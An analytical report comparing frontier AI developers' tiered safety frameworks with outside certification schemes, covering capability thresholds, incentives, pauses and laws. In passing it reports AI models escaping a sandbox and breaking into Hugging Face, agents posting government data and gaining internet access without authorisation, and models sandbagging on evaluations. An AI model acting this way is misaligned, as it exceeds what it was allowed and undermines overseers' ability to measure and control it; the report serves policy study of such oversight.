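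Businesses told the European Commission that Article 42 certification was delayed by the slow, complex process of developing schemes, rather than by the difficulty of passing an assessment. Firms cannot apply until a scheme is approved, so approving schemes faster might bring in more firms without making the requirements easier.

Firms may also see little benefit in a certificate, because they have to obey the GDPR whether or not they hold one. That began to change in April 2026, when the EDPB issued an opinion on using Europrivacy for data transfers, listed in EDPB's *Certification*. By August, the EDPB's register included a version of the seal for organisations outside the European Economic Area that receive personal data from it. A certificate can help make those transfers legal, which gives these organisations a reason to pay for one even if no customer notices the seal. If they apply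 in large numbers while firms inside Europe still don't, the low uptake so far is probably due more to how little firms gain from a certificate than to how hard it is to get.

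## How do the tiers in frontier AI safety frameworks work?

Many developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published safety frameworks that tie safeguards to the dangerous abilities the developers test for. These developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the idea to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks. All twelve explain how the developer may update the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

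Like LEED, a framework has thresholds, and crossing one brings further requirements. But a model's level describes how dangerous the model is rather than how much care its developer has taken. CMMC is the most similar of the schemes discussed so far, because a supplier's level depends on how sensitive its information is. However, the US military decides which CMMC level a contract needs, while an AI developer decides which level its own model has reached.

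### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability. All the thresholds concern severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
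| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

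Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development. If it reaches that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development too, because it could cause harm inside the company. OpenAI hadn't specified those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had specified them.

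The framework once had Low and Medium levels as well. OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in its work.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

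| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security | Show that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
| A model replaces the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded teams |
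| A widely trusted model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that models won't carry out such sabotage |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects and test models' behaviour more thoroughly | Show that even states and company insiders couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one itself |

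Only the two weapons thresholds are successive tiers. The plans are much less demanding than the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

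Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if that gain comes in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

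### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development.

Companies use the same tier names to mean different things. OpenAI calls the higher of its two levels Critical, while Google uses the word for its main thresholds. A customer who hears that a model has reached a critical level needs to know which company's framework the term comes from.

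### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends whether to treat a model as High or Critical. It also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on it and on any resulting plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report beforehand only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

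ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before broad release. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on Google DeepMind's own judgment.

The companies also write and revise the rules themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It had published nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using its thresholds from April 2025. That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*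 announced that the company was working on a framework for safety during training.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On August 6, 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

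OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public only that summer. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

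OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples are a browser and an operating system, so the decision seems to have involved judgment as well as scores. In this case, OpenAI judged cautiously.

The safeguards had to address both people who might misuse Astra and actions Astra might take without permission. In a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provide further protection, and at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Other monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), four weeks after the first warning.

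OpenAI worked out what its Critical tier required during the same weeks that it was deciding whether its own model belonged in that tier, whereas a builder aiming for LEED Platinum can read the requirements before starting.

### How frameworks compare with certificates

| | LEED | Singapore's device labels | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The US Green Building Council | The Cyber Security Agency | The developer |
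| Who decides the tier? | Outside reviewers | The agency | The developer's executives |
| Who checks? | The same reviewers, credit by credit | A laboratory, which tests devices from Level 3 | The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders it invites |
| What does the public see? | Scores and tiers | Each product's level | The policy, and reports with some parts removed |
| What does a higher tier mean? | More green features | More protections and tests | A more dangerous model that needs more safeguards |
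| What does it bring the firm? | Higher rents and sale prices, by some estimates | Easier sales in some countries, perhaps buyers' trust | Costs and delay, perhaps trust |

Anthropic has to get an outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, which are stricter conditions than in many certification schemes. OpenAI commits to outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

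Even a thorough outside check may tell the public little. Anthropic gave METR access to private data for a review of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers unable to judge who is right, whereas a hotel guest who doubts a star rating can compare the building with the list of criteria.

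### Why a developer may prefer the lower tier

Reaching Gold may let a building owner charge more rent, but a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold has to pay for safeguards and may have to delay the release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. The company also paused some training and kept other work on hold until it could move that work to more secure systems.

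Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn a developer 100, but crossing a threshold would cost 25 in safeguards and delay, leaving 75. The developer could earn 90 by making the model slightly weaker so that it stays below the threshold.

| Choice | Income | Safeguards and delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the strong model with the correct level | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Release the weaker model | 90 | 0 | 90 |
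| Release the strong model with too low a level | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If weakening the model cost 40 in lost income instead of 10, the developer would rather pay for the safeguards. But assigning the strong model too low a level would still save 25, unless the developer expected to lose more than that from being found out or from an accident. Customers pay for what a model can do, regardless of its assigned level. Developers are therefore more tempted to understate a model's abilities than to limit them.

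A cluster of models just below a threshold could have two explanations, as with the Irish homes just inside a grade. Developers might have left dangerous abilities out of their models, which would improve safety, or they might have tested the models leniently. Researchers can't look for such a cluster as they did with thousands of LEED buildings, because there are few frontier models and developers don't score them on a common scale.

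A company can get a low measurement by testing a model less thoroughly, because a model that fails at a task with a simple instruction may succeed with better tools or more attempts. To guard against this, OpenAI's rules require testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and treating the result as the least the model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover this problem. Anthropic's record of its policy changes (2026) includes an admission from 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, though the company thought the effect was probably small. A model can also distort a test by "sandbagging", or performing differently than it does in real use, which OpenAI is studying.

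A developer can also change its own thresholds. This can be legitimate, since the early thresholds were guesses about technology that didn't yet exist, and Anthropic says its automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the developer is revising a rule it has to obey, and it often knows roughly how its next model will measure against it. Builders who want a later deadline, by contrast, have to ask the Green Building Council for one.

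A developer has far more reason to avoid crossing a threshold that halts development than one that only requires a report. Anthropic's milder plans may therefore make it easier for the company to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but they also require less when one does. Its automated research threshold is an exception. Crossing it can trigger an outside review and, if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, a commitment to delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

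Some of the safeguards also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must then acknowledge the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with similarly advanced models can make a strong case for safety. Under both policies, a competitor's weak safeguards can reduce what the company has to do, whereas the points a building needs for LEED Gold don't depend on how efficient other buildings are.

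### What strict safeguards can earn

Companies still have some incentive to adopt safeguards, because safeguards can win customers, staff and the trust of governments. A bank may prefer a model that is unlikely to attack its systems, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work for a careful company. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and gives staff ways to report breaches, so it would struggle to understate a risk without some of them noticing.

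A high level can also be good advertising. When OpenAI announced that Astra could find flaws nobody else had found, it warned the public but also told security firms what the model could do for them. OpenAI planned to expand access for such customers through a programme for defenders. Critical may therefore work a little like Platinum, although it advertises the model's power rather than its safety.

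Anthropic's behaviour offers some evidence that thresholds can lead a developer to prepare early. One of its planned safeguards for automated research is an internal team or system that finds ways round its protections better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In February 2026 it set a target of January 2027 for achieving this with its chemical and biological weapons filters, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company decided a month later that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic judged its own success and might have done the same work without a threshold, but this looks more like upgrading its safeguards than trying to stay below the threshold.

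Trust is a weaker reward here because each developer writes its own framework, and customers, like the buyers in Harbaugh and colleagues' model, can't easily tell strict frameworks from lax ones. Safeguards can also put customers off. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. The developer also pays for the safeguards, but most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone else.

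### What the law requires

GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws address the frameworks but mostly let developers choose the thresholds.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", but the law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards they should trigger. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about whether the developer follows its framework. The FTC's case against TRUSTe was also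 about broken promises, not a low standard.

The RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to that December dropped this ban and followed California's approach, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

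European law comes closest to setting a substantive minimum standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whatever their own policies say. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if the risk is higher. They still propose the tiers and the acceptable risk themselves, but the EU's AI Office can challenge their choices, so the minimum standard will depend on how strictly the Office uses that power.

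Breaking a promise has worse consequences when developers have a duty to follow their own policies, which gives them a reason to promise less. They can also keep legal promises separate from voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its duties in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. If a court looked only at the documents covering legal requirements, a developer could weaken a voluntary safeguard without breaking the law, although a false public statement about its safeguards could still get it into trouble.

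## What have AI developers done at their own thresholds?

On at least five occasions since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on a threshold before they could show that a model had crossed it. These are the best-documented cases, and they are surprising because crossing a threshold adds expense and delay, which gives developers a reason to put off admitting it. The two companies have also loosened some of their rules, and in 2026 they paused or delayed training three times.

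Eight decisions by two companies are weak evidence about the industry. Companies also choose what to announce, and they have more reason to publicize a cautious decision than a lenient test, which outsiders would see only as a low reported level. The known cases therefore probably make developers look more careful than they are.

### Stronger safeguards before proof

In 2025, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the two lower tiers in use, ASL-2 and ASL-3. Under ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded against opportunistic attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 required defenses against sophisticated non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although the company had "not yet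 determined" whether the model needed those safeguards.

Anthropic's policy limited its choice here. It required ASL-3 for any model that reached the threshold and for any model that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic could still have claimed that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, but it couldn't keep the weaker safeguards by leaving the question open.

Anthropic was also ready for the higher level. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began working towards ASL-3 when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need it, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. This looks like upgrading in response to a tier, but it also made early activation cheaper. If, to use invented numbers, stricter safeguards cost 20 to build and 5 to run, a developer that has already built them pays only 5 more to declare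 the higher level, while an unprepared one pays 25 and has to delay its release. Declaring early is therefore partly a sign that the safeguards were finished, and we can't assume that the same developer would be as willing to declare the higher level if they weren't.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT agent system card* treats it as High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* system card gives the same reasoning for the thinking version of GPT-5, released a month later.

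*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, reports that ChatGPT agent did about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI rated the agent High but had not given o3 that rating in April, so a jump in test scores can't explain the change. OpenAI may have given the agent the rating too early, or it may have been too slow to give it to o3. The analysis also points out that this was the first time OpenAI argued that a system was safe because of its safeguards, and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. That means a weak filter could now damage OpenAI's argument as much as a weak test could.

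OpenAI's warning in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical is better evidence of candour than the 2025 decisions, because the company had no finished safeguards for that tier. But the warning came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A low rating would have been risky under such scrutiny, and a high one also advertised the model's power.

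| Date | Decision | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | Anthropic couldn't yet say whether the model needed it |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry | Nothing definitive |
| August 2025 | OpenAI treats GPT-5's thinking version the same way | Nothing definitive |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts to require monitoring of Astra | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical |
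| November 2026 | Anthropic decides that it has met its automated research threshold | What it expected from future models |

It is unclear whether the last decision was early. Anthropic based it on models it didn't have yet, but METR had found it plausible that the models of July 2026 were already past the threshold. The other four decisions have no comparable published outside assessment, so we mostly have the companies' word that they acted early.

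### What the companies changed in their rules

A developer can also avoid a threshold's requirements by rewriting the rule. The main revisions loosened some commitments, but not all.

| Developer and date | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Define the tests for the next tier before training a model that needs the current one | Reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever safeguards go up a tier |
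| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers theft by employees | It no longer covers employees who can get access to systems that process the weights |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pause if adequate safeguards aren't ready | Publish what all developers should do, without a promise to do it alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk is Medium or lower after safeguards | Release a High model if its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently |
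| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for what competitors do | May relax requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (proposed) | Safeguards depend mainly on the model's level | Written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues |

Anthropic justified the first change by arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so tying each set of tests to a numbered tier made the policy needlessly complicated. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published when Opus 4 came out, described the change as a retreat from an early promise. Anthropic is probably right about how abilities arrive, but the article may also be right, because the old rule made Anthropic write down what would count as the next level of danger before it had a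 commercial reason to set that threshold high.

The second change took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The employees it left out are the ones best placed to steal a model. Anthropic may have reasonably concluded that no company could defend against them at this tier, and the remaining safeguards were still stricter than ASL-2. But the tier Anthropic activated early was easier to meet than the one it had described a few weeks before. Early activation is weaker evidence of rising standards if the tier's requirements were loosened first.

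The third change is the largest. Anthropic's reason for it is that a careful developer who pauses alone may let careless ones set the pace. That is a serious argument, but if it is correct, the original promise was never credible, and for more than two years Anthropic got credit for a commitment it later decided it couldn't keep.

OpenAI's change in the fourth row is harder to classify. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards and could release it if the second score was low enough. The current version drops the second score, and OpenAI instead judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI makes the decision in both versions, but the newer wording is clearer that the model is still dangerous without its safeguards.

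### Can competitors pull safeguards up?

The exceptions for competitors' behaviour could let one careless release lower the safeguards at several companies. OpenAI's version limits this by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on an invented scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4, the exception might let OpenAI go down to 6, but not to 4. OpenAI's minimum would still depend on the least careful company in the market.

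In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also spread safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect.

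If this is right, developers benefit from strict safeguards even when customers can't judge them, because expert recruits can. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the highest standards in this race are still far too low, and that Anthropic makes short-term sacrifices for safety only sometimes. The mixture of early activations and loosened rules fits that description fairly well.

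### How well have companies kept their promises?

Individual decisions are easy to cherry-pick, so a study that scores many companies by one rubric is useful. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards, including testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. They broke the promises down into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

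OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this promise, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

A zero here means that the researchers couldn't find public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and some companies may keep such details secret for good reason, since a thief could use them. The scores are better evidence about openness than about safety. OpenAI ranked first, but nobody could have predicted from its rank that its agents would escape from a test environment a year later.

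The White House promises had no tiers either, so the study can't show whether tiered commitments work better than untiered ones. It does show that companies often make promises in a form outsiders can't check. A majority of these companies offered nothing the public could use to verify one of their most important promises, whereas most LEED-certified buildings have a published score.

### OpenAI stops training twice

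OpenAI's first halt of 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment in which researchers run a model. OpenAI attributed its new caution to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical, so a tier was at least part of the explanation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company had also begun to revise its Preparedness Framework.

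The second halt is harder to connect to a tier. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. In one case, they found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision to halt training came within hours. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

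OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. That start date is five days before the announcement, and the news reports gave a different trigger. The two accounts may describe parts of the same decision. Either way, the public had to rely on OpenAI to learn when and why it stopped training.

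The framework probably allowed this pause without clearly requiring it. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model while the safeguards for that tier remain unspecified, but it had specified them for Astra by early September. The framework also requires adequate safeguards during the development of Critical models. If the models in training were at that level, a failure to contain one of them could well have meant that OpenAI had to stop. But OpenAI explained the pause by citing what had gone wrong, not a tier.

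OpenAI also changed its practices afterwards. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the company monitors all internal use of models with tools. During the pause, OpenAI had proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so the proposal is a direction more than a finished rule.

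These substantial improvements resulted more from accidents than from thresholds. OpenAI built safeguards for Astra because of the Critical tier, but a research model still reached the internet a few weeks later.

### Anthropic delays a training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the news as part of a wider call for regulation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei says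 that no incident prompted the delay and describes it as a way for the company to hold itself to a higher standard.

Anthropic's automated research threshold probably didn't force the delay, although the company had decided the same month that it had met that threshold. The policy commits Anthropic to delay its work after crossing the threshold only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic didn't think it had such a lead. The announcement also refers to a new standard for the next generation of models, not to a tier.

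The threshold may still have contributed to the delay. Anthropic's plan for this tier includes ambitious security projects and more thorough tests of models' behaviour, and the delay gave it time for this kind of work. The tier could have shaped what the company thought it needed to do, even though it imposed no deadline. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, yet it held back a major training run before the year was over. A voluntary policy therefore seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do, whether or not it includes a promise to pause.

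### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. Lifland (2026) is less impressed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress, and in its model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only 2 to 3 days.

The gap arises because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods, and the later run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The AI Futures Project favours a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown, so it has a reason to find small measures inadequate. However, Lifland calls Amodei's essay as a whole a step in the right direction.

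The same group also modelled a waiting period between finishing a stronger model and using it for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first.

| Waiting period, if it applies throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
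| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. The longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, a two-week wait appears to slow progress more than a six-week delay to one run, because it slows each round of improvement and the effects add up.

These figures don't measure what the six weeks were mainly for. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The estimate is a good reason not to call the delay a major slowdown. Whether the delay raises Anthropic's safety standard depends on what the company does before January, and it hasn't yet published the results. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against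 misuse improve. That pause has a more obvious commercial cost.

### The legal line at 10²⁶ operations

Some thresholds are based on the computing used to train a model instead of what the model can do. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes reinforcement learning and other later training. This kind of threshold is much easier to apply than a capability threshold, because a developer can count operations without deciding how dangerous a model is.

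The compute threshold may also miss important models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable to the law's total.

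Nothing Kaplan writes supports the suspicion, which we might have from the evidence on buildings and refrigerators, that Anthropic stayed just below a legal threshold on purpose. Kaplan credits better algorithms, which have contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Many of the models also used considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a company trying to avoid the law would have no reason to stay so far below the threshold. Anthropic would also gain little by avoiding the law, since it already publishes a framework and risk reports voluntarily.

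Better algorithms can quickly make such a line out of date. Anthropic's policy uses a baseline in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with a third as many after one year and a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, after two. The model built after two years would be just as dangerous but far below California's line. It would still be slightly above the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

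SB 53 probably covers Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the law's threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, infers that the largest Claude models may well have exceeded it. But the law requires a developer to apply its published framework and release a transparency report only for models above the threshold. A smaller Claude model could therefore advance the frontier while covered only by Anthropic's voluntary policy. A newer company with efficient methods and no model above the threshold would have neither duty, however capable its models were.

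New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three as having laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Another gap in SB 53 is that it didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and Kaplan's figures give it a strong reason to reconsider the law's threshold.

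OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss takes account of better algorithms, and a shared scale would show whether developers were stopping just short of a limit. But Kaplan, who welcomes the idea, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could keep its promise on loss and still make its models much more capable in that stage.

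## Could outside certification with tiers work for frontier AI?

Under outside certification, AI developers would no longer decide what each tier requires or whether they have met it. No tiered safety certificate for frontier developers seems to exist yet. Companies that build or use AI can apply for two certificates, each with a single level, and researchers have proposed four levels of audit. Some organisations also rate developers or their models without requiring an application.

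### Certificates for management and for agents

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, much as ISO 14001 is for environmental management. According to Sensiba, an accredited certifier, the American accreditation board approved the first certifier for the standard in September 2024. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard covers the management system rather than how an AI agent behaves. A company with a sound procedure for assessing risks can hold the certificate even if one of its models turns out to be dangerous.

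AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. An agent might, for example, follow hidden instructions in a web page or take actions nobody authorised. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a compliance service, the certification has 51 requirements and involves a yearly audit, with technical tests at least every quarter. Certified vendors get a badge for their websites and sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from one such vendor.

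The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. TRUSTe had no such reason. But insurance works best for ordinary losses, and a startup couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. The certificate also reveals little about how a developer trains its models or uses them internally, because AIUC-1 covers an agent that a company sells.

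### Four levels of audit

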